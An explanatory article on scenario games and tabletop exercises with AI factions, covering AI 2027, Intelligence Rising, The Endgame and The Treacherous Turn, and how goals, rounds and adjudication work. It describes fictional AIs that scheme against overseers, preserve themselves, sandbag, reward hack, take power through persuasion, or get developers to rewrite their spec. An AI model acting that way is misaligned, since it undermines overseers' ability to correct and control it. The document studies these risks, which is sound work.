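# Scenario games about power among AI systems

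## What is a scenario game with AI factions, and where did it come from?

In a scenario game, people act out roles in a described future while a facilitator, or a set of rules, decides what follows from their choices. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes one such session with about a dozen people. One played the US President, another his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to set his character's starting values. Under the values he rolled, the AI had to choose its own survival if that conflicted with what was right for humanity.

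Adler and the organisers, a forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, let dice decide because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The person, team or language model in Adler's seat is called the AI player and acts for one or more AI factions. A faction is a set of running AI systems that act together towards the same goals. Most of the other players represent governments and companies, and the main interest of the game is who ends up with power over whom, and how.

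### How the method works

Each player gets a role with some goals and some means of pursuing them. In each round, the facilitator describes the situation, the players choose their actions, and the results become the situation for the next round. A round represents a period of fictional time, and its length varies widely between games. Adler's 30-minute rounds each covered a few months. In *Intelligence Rising*, an AI race game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, one round covers two years.

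Players can act openly or in secret, so only the facilitator sees every action. When there is an AI player, its goals can be the biggest secret, because the other players can infer them only from its behaviour.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when players act, such as whether the theft succeeds if China's player orders spies to steal an American model. This step is called adjudication, and a facilitator can do it by judgement, by dice, by fixed rules or with the help of a language model.

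Afterwards the players usually discuss what happened, and this debrief can matter as much as the moves. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a game in Washington in which the AI openly went rogue. The players shut it down internationally and unplugged every server, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The group largely agreed at the end that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they counted the game as lost. They were experienced people, so their judgement is some evidence that the AI would have won, but it is weaker evidence than "lost" suggests because they didn't play out the final defeat.

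### What it is not

A written scenario can cover the same subject as a game, but its author chooses every side's moves. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a roughly 6,000-word story about rival AIs. Its author could revise any faction's plan until the plot made sense, whereas a player in a game has to respond to opponents' unexpected moves.

Unlike a single playthrough of a scenario game, a probabilistic forecast gives an outcome a probability, such as "a 30% chance by 2030", and one can check such probabilities over many forecasts. Scenarios and forecasts can still inform each other. *Scenario forecasting workshop* describes a workshop where participants wrote a five-stage story running from the present to artificial superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task). They then asked one another when they would expect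 superintelligence if they had watched the story come true up to a given stage.

In game theory, unlike in a scenario game, the modeller fixes the moves and payoffs beforehand and derives what rational players would do. Suppose two AI companies can each race or pause. Call a company's payoff *T* if it races while the other pauses, *R* if both pause, *P* if both race and *S* if it pauses alone. If *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. This conclusion is only as reliable as the payoffs and the list of moves. A scenario game can't prove such a result, but its players can make moves the modeller left out, such as leaking a memo to the press or asking the President to seize the rival's data centres.

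Finally, a benchmark gives many AI systems the same tasks and compares their scores. Benchmarks have become harder to distinguish from scenario games now that language models can play. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's chat model each play the company that built them, in yearly steps. A three-tier jury updates the world, as in a game, and evaluates the models' behaviour, somewhat as a benchmark would.

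### From wargames to AGI games

Scenario games with AI factions draw on two older practices, wargames and tabletop exercises. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and to think about future wars, and they still run many of them. Air University's *Past, Future and Recurring War Games*, a US Air Force list, has entries from 2014 to March 2026. Emergency planners use tabletop exercises, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Tabletop exercises* defines as informal meetings in which an emergency team discusses its roles and responses, usually with a facilitator. The team may face only a hazard such as a flood or a fire, so games with an AI faction keep the discussion format and add a thinking opponent, as in a wargame.

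By 2021 people were also using wargames for general futurism. In *Utopia or Oblivion?*, Gartenstein-Ross and Urban draw lessons from a futures game of the same name, which Canada's defence department and Johns Hopkins University hosted that spring.

Intelligence Rising brought the approach to AI. Its originator, Shahar Avin, got the idea after joining a three-person role-play about AI futures in Oxford in 2017, which according to CSER "did not end well". From 2018 his game was free-form. Players could try anything, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. The designers later formally defined the actors, their resources and how actions resolve.

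Ryan Blough seems to have come to the idea in a different way. His proposal *Wargaming AGI Development* (Blough, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong in the spring of 2022, began from a frustration with debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work). In a series of published conversations from late 2021, the debaters kept asking one another for concrete situations to test a point, and Blough thought wargames would generate them.

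Wargamers already reason about capabilities that do not exist yet, and this persuaded him. He described a game in which six student teams of about five people fought three near-future wars at once. Beforehand, each team had $200 billion to spend on a menu of about 75 items, and nobody wanted another aircraft carrier. The American team spent a huge part of its money on a failed attempt to develop quantum computing. It also paid for diplomacy, without which Germany and two other NATO members would not have come to fight in Poland.

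Blough wanted to expand investing and diplomacy and cut back fighting. National budgets would become the funding of AI and alignment organisations, military units would become researchers, and the intelligence rules would cover how secretive each organisation is. He knew of no military rule to borrow for alignment. He also suggested first asking people who had thought hard about the subject to name the six to eight most important dimensions, then choosing the source games. His list of elements did not include the AI itself as a player, because he thought fighting the AGI was not the point.

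One reader replied that military games are far better grounded, and that AI scenarios are so speculative that it would be incredibly hard to design ones with useful output. Blough mostly agreed. He said a game built on a good model of war has some predictive power, while an AGI game would have none at this stage. But he argued that an AGI game would give people plausible, concrete situations to compare with their own models of the future. It would also let several factors interact at once, whereas most discussion takes them one at a time. Players would all know the same events, which should make later discussion faster.

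I think that defence is fair but narrow. Players have reason to re-examine a theory if a game produces a situation it cannot handle, but they learn very little from a situation that fits it. Another reader pointed Blough to Avin, who had already been running such games for some years. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called for these games, using as its model five political exercises with 175 participants that tested how American institutions would cope with an authoritarian president.

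### AI 2027 and the games behind it

The best-known product of these games is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By September, a later model, Agent-4, does research better than any human and secretly works against the company. It is caught on circumstantial evidence, and a committee of people from the company and the government must decide whether to keep going. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The Hungarian magazine Qubit, in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), calls both grim because either humanity loses control of its machines entirely, or a few executives and politicians hold more power than anyone in history.

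The most specific count of the games that went into the scenario is approximately 25 tabletop exercises, given in its introduction. On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project gives the number as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, and separately reports having developed and run over 30 iterations of its exercise. These figures are compatible, since 25 is more than a dozen and the larger total may include games that did not shape the text.

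The games were one of several inputs, along with trend extrapolation and feedback from over 100 people. According to the authors, their main contribution was to force detail. Someone playing an AI has to specify how it would win, while someone writing a story could just assume that an AI able to outthink people in most domains would find a way.

The AI 2027 scenario has also shaped the exercise, which now starts inside it, in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China is running a stolen version. The AI Futures Project picked this moment as the last one that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, with governments likely to consider extreme moves soon after. This is a good starting point, but a game that ends up resembling AI 2027 is poor evidence for the scenario, because the same people wrote the scenario and set up the game.

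The forecast dates have also changed. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their next large scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It recommends a course of action in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

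### Weights, copies and factions

AI 2027 also illustrates some of the vocabulary of these games. A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it up. In the story, they fill a file of about three terabytes, which the thieves steal from some 25 servers in under two hours. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once. By March 2027, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of one model working in parallel.

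Compute (computing capacity) plays much the same role in these games as troop numbers do in a wargame, because the supply of chips limits what a faction can do. A faction's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing that it runs on or controls. In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% in August 2027 and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10%. The White House draws up a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of the trailing American companies, which would raise its share to 50% without any new chips.

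Two kinds of text guide what the copies do. A model spec is the developer's document on how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Developers train the model on it, but they cannot inspect the trained model to confirm that it learned what the spec says. A system prompt gives standing instructions to a particular running copy, so two copies with the same weights can have different tasks.

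A model is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended, even if it isn't plotting against them. In AI 2027, Agent-3 is misaligned because it tries to look good to its overseers and is honest only where its honesty could be checked in training. It does not scheme against its overseers, but Agent-4 does. These would be very different roles for an AI player.

There is a good case for treating the 200,000 copies of Agent-4 as one character. They went through the same training, and their owner has them working on the same projects. People inside OpenBrain say "Agent-4 thinks that" and mean the whole collective. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, even though a single copy does not mind being shut down, which happens all the time in ordinary research work.

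One argument for treating copies of an AI as several factions is that, after the weights are stolen, they run in both America and China for owners who are trying to beat each other. Different system prompts can produce a milder split within one country or company. AIs can also be united without sharing weights, since Agent-4 plans to build a successor with a new architecture that is loyal to Agent-4. So it makes sense to define a faction by common action towards common goals. The designer still has to choose between one AI mind and several, because a game with one mind and a game with five quarrelling ones will tend to produce different stories about power.

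### Why people play

Some people play to explore how AGI might go, and the AI Futures Project says the exercise has informed its own thinking on the subject. A group with this aim wants long sessions, strange moves and a facilitator who knows enough to rule on those moves.

Others want to train decision-makers. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says the research organisation has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and industry leaders. The 26 games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* typically seated 10 to 16 players for two hours and gave them a plausible crisis to deal with. Trainers need sessions that busy people can attend and that work much the same way each time. The designers of Intelligence Rising made play more consistent and facilitation less demanding, partly by simplifying how the game resolves unusual actions. That simplification is a drawback for people who use games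 to explore, because unusual actions are what they want to see.

*Rehearsing the future* argues that tabletop exercises are typically expensive and reserved for elites. To teach the public, it offers a free, AI-powered, single-player version about election misinformation. Anyone can play it at home, but there are no other human players. One of the military writers Blough quoted thought there was a big difference between fighting an algorithm and fighting another human being.

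Using a game to teach can also conflict with using it for research. One stated aim of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students. That is a reasonable goal for a workshop, but if players leave more worried than they arrived, the game has had its intended effect, so their worry is not independent evidence that the danger is real.

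## How is a session run?

People who want to run the AI Futures Project's exercise, or have the organisers run it for them, start by filling in a form on the AI 2027 website. The project says the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Adler published an account of one session in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. That session took five hours and had a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. Another player said a different session took more than six hours, so an organiser who books a room for only four may have to cut the debrief.

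### Casting and briefing

Organisers try to match roles to what people know. In Adler's session, the players drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security, and every character had some influence over how AI develops. Adler names the President, the chief of staff, the safety community and the AI as characters. Another session also had players for China, the leading AI companies and Europe. Having one player represent the whole safety community is a big simplification, because its real members disagree, and one may go to the press while another keeps working inside a company.

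Who gets which role can matter a lot. In one online game of Intelligence Rising, someone who had played before asked the facilitator for the role of China. This player expected the others to be kind people who wanted AI to go well, planned to take advantage of their goodwill, and largely succeeded. The player later admitted that the head start had been a little unfair on the others.

The briefing then covers the rules and the opening situation. In its briefing for a wargame about a fictitious US-China crisis, the Hoover Institution (2023) asked players to respect even rules that seemed counterintuitive or unrealistic. This is sensible because a player who disputes the premise in the second round uses up everybody's time. Players can raise those objections in the debrief.

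Players also need to know how to treat their characters. In the player slides for Intelligence Rising, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers ask people to embody the character and act as it might. This is difficult. One of the two people who played the United States in the online game switched between modelling a real administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated it. A game with many such altruists will make international agreements look easier than they are.

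An AI Futures session usually opens with the April 2027 situation described earlier. In Adler's session, AI abilities grew at the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, so the facilitator needs a timetable of what AI can do in each round. The timetable also limits how long governments have to act. Another session started about nine months before superintelligence. If each round represents three months, players have three rounds to negotiate a treaty, and a player who spends the first round learning the rules loses a third of that time.

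Facilitators of simpler exercises can prepare nearly everything in advance. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) is for groups of three to five people, including the facilitator, who discuss a fixed AI scenario at their own organisation. The facilitator sends out reading beforehand, then introduces "injects" (new information that increases the pressure) one after another, exactly as written. A fixed script would work badly in a game where players can change the world. For example, news that China has stolen a model makes no sense if the American players gave China the model a round earlier. The facilitator of an open-ended game therefore needs a stock of optional events and enough knowledge of AI and politics to invent new ones.

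### Inside a round

In each half-hour round, the players talk to one another before they declare what their characters do. Some of these conversations happen away from the table, because a President negotiating a deal with a company may not want China's player to hear it.

Half an hour leaves very little time for negotiation. If each of twelve players takes one minute to declare an action and the facilitator takes another minute to rule on it, the players have only six minutes left to negotiate several months of world politics. The facilitator therefore has to rule quickly on minor moves and save time for the ones that could change the course of the game.

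Faculty at the US Army War College give themselves far more time to judge plans than an AI Futures facilitator, who has to judge equally complicated plans within minutes and mostly from what people say aloud. War Room (2026) reports that student teams at the college end each turn with a 30-minute briefing and a written plan, usually of five to ten pages. One faculty member then immediately summarises the main results, while the others spend 30 to 60 minutes on a detailed report.

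Players need a private way to tell the facilitator about secret moves. In the online game of Intelligence Rising, they could speak to the facilitator in a private call. In a Contrary Research game set in the world of AI 2027, all five teams submit their decisions privately, and a language model works out the results. Intelligence Rising also limits secrecy by requiring each team to make one of its two actions per round public, so even a very secretive team leaves some evidence for its rivals.

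If the facilitator spends ten minutes in the corridor with the AI player every round, the other players will guess that the AI is hiding something. To help keep the AI player's goals secret, the facilitator can collect a written note from every player in every round, including those who have nothing to hide. This takes a few minutes when the game is played around a physical table.

### Three ways to decide what happens

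Games differ most in how they settle contested actions. Some let players try anything that would be possible in real life, and the facilitator decides the result. Others give players a list of moves, and the rules determine the consequences. The AI Futures exercise is close to the first kind, while Intelligence Rising combines free actions with scores and dice.

Suppose an American AI company has finished a model far better than the one it sells. The player running the company wants to use the new model for research for a few months without telling the government. The player writes to the facilitator that only thirty employees will have access and that the company will keep briefing officials on the older model. In the same round, the player acting as President orders the intelligence agencies to watch AI companies more closely.

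A facilitator who rules by **judgement** would start by asking where the model runs, who will notice that so many chips are busy, and whether any of the thirty employees have friends in government. If the company has no good answer to the last question, the facilitator might decide that the secret holds for this round but that a worried employee will call an official in the next. This method can take account of any detail a player thinks of, and it allows partial success. But the outcome depends on what the facilitator already believes. If the facilitator thinks AI companies always leak, every such plan will fail, and the players may leave believing the game showed that secrecy is impossible.

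With **dice**, the facilitator sets the odds and lets chance do the rest. In Intelligence Rising a 5 or a 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success, which gives one die a chance of 1/3. A facilitator who thinks secrecy is easier than that could let the company succeed on a 3 or higher, a chance of 2/3. But the company has to stay hidden in every round. With a separate roll each time, the chance that the secret survives *n* rounds is

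(2/3)ⁿ

which is about 44% after two rounds and 30% after three. So a plan that will probably survive any single round will probably fail over the game. A facilitator who rolls only once, at the start, makes long-term secrecy look much too easy. Dice do stop the facilitator from choosing the ending, but the facilitator still chooses the odds.

**Fixed resource rules** would settle the matter by counting. Say the company has 10 units of compute and the new model takes 4, leaving 6 to serve customers. The company's income falls, and every other player can see that. The company may also assign units of talent to concealment, and the government may assign units of its budget to monitoring. If the government assigns more than the company, it finds the model. The company's player therefore knows before committing that 3 units of concealment will defeat 2 of monitoring. Nobody has to argue with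 the facilitator, and a second group can play under identical conditions. However, the rules do not cover the employee who calls an official, because their designer did not think of it. To set the rules, the designer also had to guess how hard it is to hide a model, as the facilitator did when setting the odds.

In the online game of Intelligence Rising, the American players had signed an agreement against research into more capable AI, but they let Alphabet's player break it to work on cyber weapons. Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue AGI. The player wanted to do this in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, and had already openly assigned staff to the research, so the rules no longer allowed it to be hidden. The American team had used both of its actions for the round and had about two minutes to respond, and China attacked Alphabet.

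The facilitator later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project secret, because it had stronger cyber capabilities than its government. A roll should have decided this, but the move came as a surprise. So one contested action involved a rule about staff, a judgement about cyber capabilities and a roll that the facilitator never made. Combining the three methods is reasonable, but players need to know which one will apply before they act.

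### The Endgame and the case for light rules

The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, goes much further towards free play. About 40 people tested it in Berkeley in early 2026, over three rounds. Teams of three played OpenAI, the US government and other organisations, while other teams played investors (called Capital) and The Public. Phoenix planned to present the game to AI executives at a conference the same week and then never run it again.

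The Endgame sets no limits on resources. OpenAI's team can release a new model, or China's team can launch a cyberattack, just by declaring it. Phoenix trusted people to stay in character and not claim absurd powers, and he decided the results himself.

A game designer who attended the test found the idea very interesting but the rules too thin. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (a megagame is a game for dozens of players in many teams), the designer complains that players could not tell what the facilitator would allow. They did not know whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as its action, whether it could do something else as well, or what would happen if its plan conflicted with another team's. The designer argues that without an upper limit on actions, a team like OpenAI or the United States can do too much in one turn for the simulation to be useful.

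The proposed remedy is a set of five resources:

- *Fabrication*, the ability to make chips, is slow and expensive to acquire, and losing it is devastating.
- *Infrastructure* keeps the chip factories and data centres going.
- *Compute* runs existing models and trains new ones.
- *Talent* is necessary for training models, at least at first.
- *Capital* buys the other resources and stakes in other factions.

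A team that wanted a factory in Texas would then know what it cost and what it had to give up. Facilitators could also change one number, such as China's starting compute, and play again. This helps in comparing sessions, because in a free-form game nobody can be sure whether a different result came from the new starting situation or from the facilitator's mood.

Resources would not have fixed everything that went wrong in Berkeley, though. The Public's three players had so little to do that they spent two rounds grumbling, then tried to launch a coup against the US government, and the game ended without settling whether it worked. Capital or talent tokens might have shown that they were too weak to try, but would not have helped the facilitator decide how soldiers respond to a coup. Phoenix had already dropped the European Union because its players found little to do, which is more a problem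 with roles than with resources. There was also confusion about whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people abusing powerful models whose safeguards had been bypassed. A sentence in the briefing could have cleared this up.

There is also a good argument for light rules. Phoenix had little time and a busy audience, and the designer accepts that the game had to be very quick to teach. Forty people in teams of three make about 13 teams, so tracking five resources for each would mean setting, explaining and updating about 65 numbers. In the Army War College's own wargames, rigid rules became the focus of the exercise and slowed it down, so the faculty went back to free adjudication, now with a language model to help them.

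The best evidence on whether players learn more from a longer game comes from someone who played both. The Endgame took this player 1.5 hours and the AI Futures game more than six, and the player thought they had perhaps learned about as much from each, which would make The Endgame about four times as efficient. But this is one person's impression, and someone who already knows one AI game will pick up a second one faster. Both games frustrated the player because a facilitator who was short of time had to improvise responses to creative strategies, and the player wanted to be able to trust that those responses were realistic.

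A facilitator can partly address this complaint without a full resource system by limiting each team to two actions, as in Intelligence Rising, and telling players the rough odds before they commit. In the example above, the company's player would hear that hiding the model has a two-in-three chance each round and could then decide whether to try. These rules take less than a minute to explain. They would also have settled whether a team could build a factory and do something else, though they would not make sessions as comparable as fixed starting numbers would.

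### Ending and debrief

Most AI Futures sessions end when somebody develops superintelligence. This is a natural place to stop, but it often leaves open the most important question, which is what the superintelligence does next. Intelligence Rising has the same difficulty. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 388*, quotes its researchers as saying that a dice roll is typically still needed to decide the ending, even when players have agreed to slow down until AGI is verifiably safe and nobody has managed to break the agreement. A careful group can therefore lose on an unlucky roll, and people who hear only that humanity lost will draw the wrong lesson about the group's choices.

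Some games also have winners. In the online game of Intelligence Rising, a team won if it stayed three points ahead of everyone else for a round in military power, soft power, budget or cyber power. One of the American players felt pressed to support Alphabet's gamble on AGI because it seemed better than letting China win, and later wished for a way for all sides to win together. The designer who criticised The Endgame thinks victory by points makes little sense in a game about an existential threat, but still wants some winning condition so that the game is satisfying to play. Such a rule is fine for a game night, but it rewards players for not cooperating, which is a problem if the purpose is to find out whether governments would cooperate.

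In the debrief, players can reveal their secret moves and say which results they found hard to believe. Organisers who adapted the AI Futures exercise for animal advocates asked afterwards what had felt realistic, what hadn't worked and what they could improve. Hoover also had its players fill in a survey before the game. An organiser needs answers from before and after the game to tell whether a worried player became worried during the session or already was.

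Much of what comes out in a debrief never reaches the public. Some AI Futures sessions run under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they heard but forbids them to reveal who said it or who was there. An official can then play a President who ignores every warning without being named in the press. One player who published lessons from such a session would not say which role they had played or with whom. Readers therefore cannot check whether an AI faction did well because its position was strong or because the best player had that role.

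The rule allows organisers to publish a round-by-round list of moves under role names, as long as the roles do not identify people. Such a list would make sessions much easier to compare. At present, which details become public depends a good deal on luck. For example, figures for how much compute each AI faction held in that session came out only because a reader questioned the account online and somebody involved in the game replied.

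The players and facilitator of the online Intelligence Rising game, by contrast, published accounts under their own names. The Alphabet player's account shows that the company's open race for AGI was partly a misunderstanding of the rules. A reader with only the facilitator's summary could take the race as a serious guess about how such a company would behave.

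## Who plays the AI, and how are its goals chosen?

Adler started his game as the only AI player. According to Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out*, the other characters included the branches of the US government, China's government and AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its trailing rivals, safety teams inside and outside the companies, and the public and press. Some of these characters asked his AI for advice about superintelligence, which was risky because its goals had been chosen by rolling dice.

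### The goal draw

In AI Futures games, the AI player draws the AI's goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. For this goal draw, Adler used an ordinary pair of dice, which were also rolled occasionally when it was unclear how an event would turn out.

The mixtures are the hardest for other players to recognise. Adler's AI wasn't evil, so it could behave well as long as its survival wasn't at stake. In another session, the AI wanted to follow its developer's model spec but also had a habit of myopic reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring of its current task without any long-term plan. One participant thought the game was unrealistic because this starting mix was so optimistic.

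The draw reflects the organisers' uncertainty about real AIs, but it also improves the game. AI 2027 probably leads players to expect a scheming AI. If they were always right, the President's best plan would be to shut the AI down as early as possible, and nobody would have to think about when to trust it. With a draw, the President can go wrong either by trusting a schemer or by crippling an AI that would have helped. Players do make the second kind of mistake. In one session, the Western AI was aligned but kept announcing that it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and the horrified Western players assumed it was misaligned.

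The draw also restrains the AI player, who might otherwise choose goals that fit their own views about AI.

The AI player has to know the result, and so does a facilitator who rules on the AI's secret moves. The other players may learn it only in the debrief. But secrecy doesn't guarantee caution. *AI 92*, a LessWrong post that includes lessons from one such game, reports that players felt a stronger pull than expected towards just trusting the AIs and accepting that everyone was doomed if the AIs were misaligned.

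Intelligence Rising also leaves safety partly to chance, but it does so through the dice roll that typically decides its ending. Drawing the AI's goals early is better for teaching people to spot misalignment, because the AI acts on those goals in every round and leaves clues. A final roll provides no such clues, but it is simpler to run and needs no AI player.

### How the table changes the result

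Suppose an organiser uses a ten-sided die and three possible sets of goals. All the numbers here are invented. Humans win 90% of games against an aligned AI, 50% against an AI with mixed goals and 10% against a misaligned one. The organiser assigns 1 and 2 on the die to aligned goals, 3 to 7 to mixed goals and 8 to 10 to misaligned goals. The overall share of human wins is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46

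or 46%. The table below compares this with two other ways of dividing up the die.

| Invented example | Humans win | Balanced draw | Pessimistic draw | Optimistic draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 90% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Mixed goals | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| **Human wins overall** | | **46%** | **30%** | **62%** |

The organiser can therefore double the share of human wins without anybody playing differently. A claim that humans won half of all sessions means little unless the organiser also publishes the distribution. Reporting results separately for each kind of AI is better still, because readers who disagree with the organiser's probabilities can then use their own.

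A small number of games can also mislead a group. With the balanced draw, the chance of never meeting a misaligned AI in three games is 0.7³, or about 34%. A group that stopped there might conclude that AI is easy to manage.

Goldman reports that Adler's game had a surprise addition, a second player with a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government. If two AIs draw their goals separately from the balanced table, the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7²). Separate draws make sense if two companies trained their models independently. If China is running stolen weights, one draw for both is more plausible, because the copies went through the same training.

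The organiser should also decide in advance how much a safety test can reveal. Say that an aligned AI passes a test 95% of the time, a mixed one 90% and a misaligned one 80%, again with invented numbers. After a pass, the probability that the AI is misaligned is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

which is barely lower than the original 30%. Something like this happened in a 2026 AI Futures session. The AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits, and the American companies' tests missed the problem because they mainly looked for outrageous actions that this AI wouldn't have taken anyway. The player who described the game knew of no really good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion either, because it is difficult to build realistic situations in which to test them.

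### Layered goals and the model spec

The AI in that 2026 session had goals that included gaining power and following its spec, for which the players used OpenAI's current model spec as a reference. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow the spec, its player was to rank principles such as human rights above obeying the system prompt.

An invented case shows how the ranking works. The board of an AI company dismisses the chief executive, who still controls the data centre, and each side writes a new system prompt. Neither prompt threatens anyone's rights, so the first layer doesn't decide between them and the AI obeys whichever prompt is running. If the winner then orders the AI to hunt down critical journalists, the AI refuses because human rights rank above the prompt. But if its only instruction is to make the company stronger, the AI can choose the method that also gives it the most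 power.

In the session, a power struggle of this kind took place at an American AI company, and it became important who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt. This probably wouldn't have come up in a game that gave the AI a single goal, such as "gain power". The AI player also had copies of the AI with different system prompts come into conflict with one another.

An AI that follows its spec won't necessarily obey its owners. In the session with the optimistic mix, the AI cared about human flourishing, as its spec required, but didn't trust the company's leaders to want the same. Players who take "aligned" to mean obedient will misread such an AI. Vague principles create a similar problem, since an AI player who wants to overthrow a government can usually argue that the government violates human rights. As a precaution, the AI player can write down the ranking before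 the first round, with a sentence on what each layer forbids.

An AI can also get around the whole ranking by persuading the humans who write the spec to change it to match the AI's own values. It can then do what it wants while following the rules. The player who described the 2026 session thought a misaligned AI could become dangerous this way even if it followed its spec and accepted correction. The player suggested that developers put more weight on the AI accepting correction, and especially on it not having undue influence over its users, but wasn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

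One reader of that account expected future AIs to get many of their goals from system prompts and the software around the model, with the spec mostly setting limits. If that is right, a single draw for the whole model is too simple. The organiser could instead draw the limits once and give each large group of copies its own task.

### Playing something cleverer than any human

However well an organiser designs the draw, a person still has to act on the result. Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. A human victory over an AI player is therefore weak evidence that humans would win in reality. An AI victory seems to be stronger evidence if the facilitator judged the plan fairly, because a superintelligence could presumably find any plan that a person found in half an hour. Most remedies for the AI player's limited intelligence make it harder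 to establish that the judging was fair.

The most common remedy is a **capability ladder**, on which the AI becomes more capable each round. Adler's AI also got better at training even more powerful AIs. The designer who criticised The Endgame's thin rules has proposed a steeper ladder. The AI team would mostly watch at the start, because a game that begins in early 2027 probably shouldn't have a superintelligence already loose in a data centre. Each new model would earn money for its company but might also be dangerous. As the models improved, the AI team would gain powers such as launching cyberattacks, persuading people, and taking control of money, computing capacity or even military units. By about the sixth level, the AI would be nearly unstoppable unless the whole world put everything else aside to fight it. The designer thinks an even contest from the first turn would be boring and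 would teach people little about the real danger.

A ladder like this settles much of the result before anyone plays. The order in which abilities arrive matters as well as their speed. *AI 92* reports that the timing of abilities such as superhuman persuasion made a big difference. In the 2026 session, an AI could take over by persuasion early in the game, when its persuasion was very good but not yet superhuman, because past a certain point every important person needed an AI adviser. If persuasion had come two rounds later, the humans would have had more time to negotiate. One reader of *AI 92* liked the idea of rolling dice for such assumptions. That would be fairer than always using the designer's favourite order, though the designer would still choose which orders were possible.

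**Generous rulings** let the AI succeed with a plan that its player can't fully explain, on the grounds that a cleverer mind would fill in the gaps. Suppose a plan needs three separate steps to succeed, and the facilitator raises the chance of each from 1/3 to 2/3. The chance that the whole plan works rises eightfold, from about 4% to 30%. Generous rulings also remove much of the reason for having an AI player, which is to make somebody work out how the AI would carry out its plan. A facilitator can limit both problems by being generous about technical details, such as how to break into a server, and strict about anything that depends on how people react.

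**A team or crowd** at least adds more ideas. The Endgame had three people play the AI, and a reader of the proposals for improving it suggested using an online audience that could work together with much higher bandwidth than the human players. A crowd can examine twenty plans while the President's player considers one. However, its members may disagree, keep secrets badly or choose the funniest plan. A real AI might be just as quick without being so disorganised.

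**Private information** gives the AI player an advantage without requiring the player to be cleverer. The Endgame's critic would keep the AI's true capabilities secret so that the others could underestimate it. A facilitator could also show the AI player some of the other players' secret notes, on the assumption that the AI reads their messages. This makes surprise attacks easier, but it doesn't make the player better at devising plans. Showing the AI player every note also assumes that no government or company can keep a secret from the AI, and whether they can may be what the players came to explore.

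Organisers can also use **a language model** as the AI player. It can write plans much faster than a person and draws on far more text. So far, the models in *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* play the companies that built them, not AIs inside those companies. When researchers tried off-the-shelf models in a wargame of scripted events in 2024, the models' reasoning was brittle, and they invented facts and broke rules. Models have improved a lot since then, but one trained to be helpful may still play a ruthless AI too gently. It may also repeat takeover stories from its training data, which players could mistake for independent predictions.

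### The Treacherous Turn

The Treacherous Turn, an open-source tabletop role-playing game, takes the team approach to its limit by having all the players jointly run one misaligned AI in the near future. The game master (its name for the facilitator) runs the humans who oppose them. The game began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, as a project mentored by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. He announced its release in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023). He had long ago fantasised about such a game, and he thinks people can find weaknesses in AI safety plans by looking at them from a misaligned AI's point of view.

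The AI in this game is always misaligned, so the players don't draw a goal for it. They know this from the start and can spend the whole session working out how the AI would achieve its goals. The four chapters of rules explain how the players portray the AI together and advise the game master on portraying the world around it.

The rules of The Treacherous Turn divide the AI's abilities into areas called theories, such as physical, digital and epistemic theory. Each player typically controls one of the AI's specialisations and manages its upgrades and insights, according to the game's *Web Tool*. Dividing the AI like this gives everyone something to do, and a plan that needs several kinds of skill also needs several players to agree.

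The players keep a shared log of possible plans and mark each one green when the AI carries it out, so the log becomes a rough history of the campaign. The game also has a "long mode", in which the players spend compute points on computational actions while a tracker counts the turns. This works much like the resource systems described earlier, except that the resource is the AI's own thinking power. The web tool also helps the game master with dice, arithmetic, the passage of time and background events.

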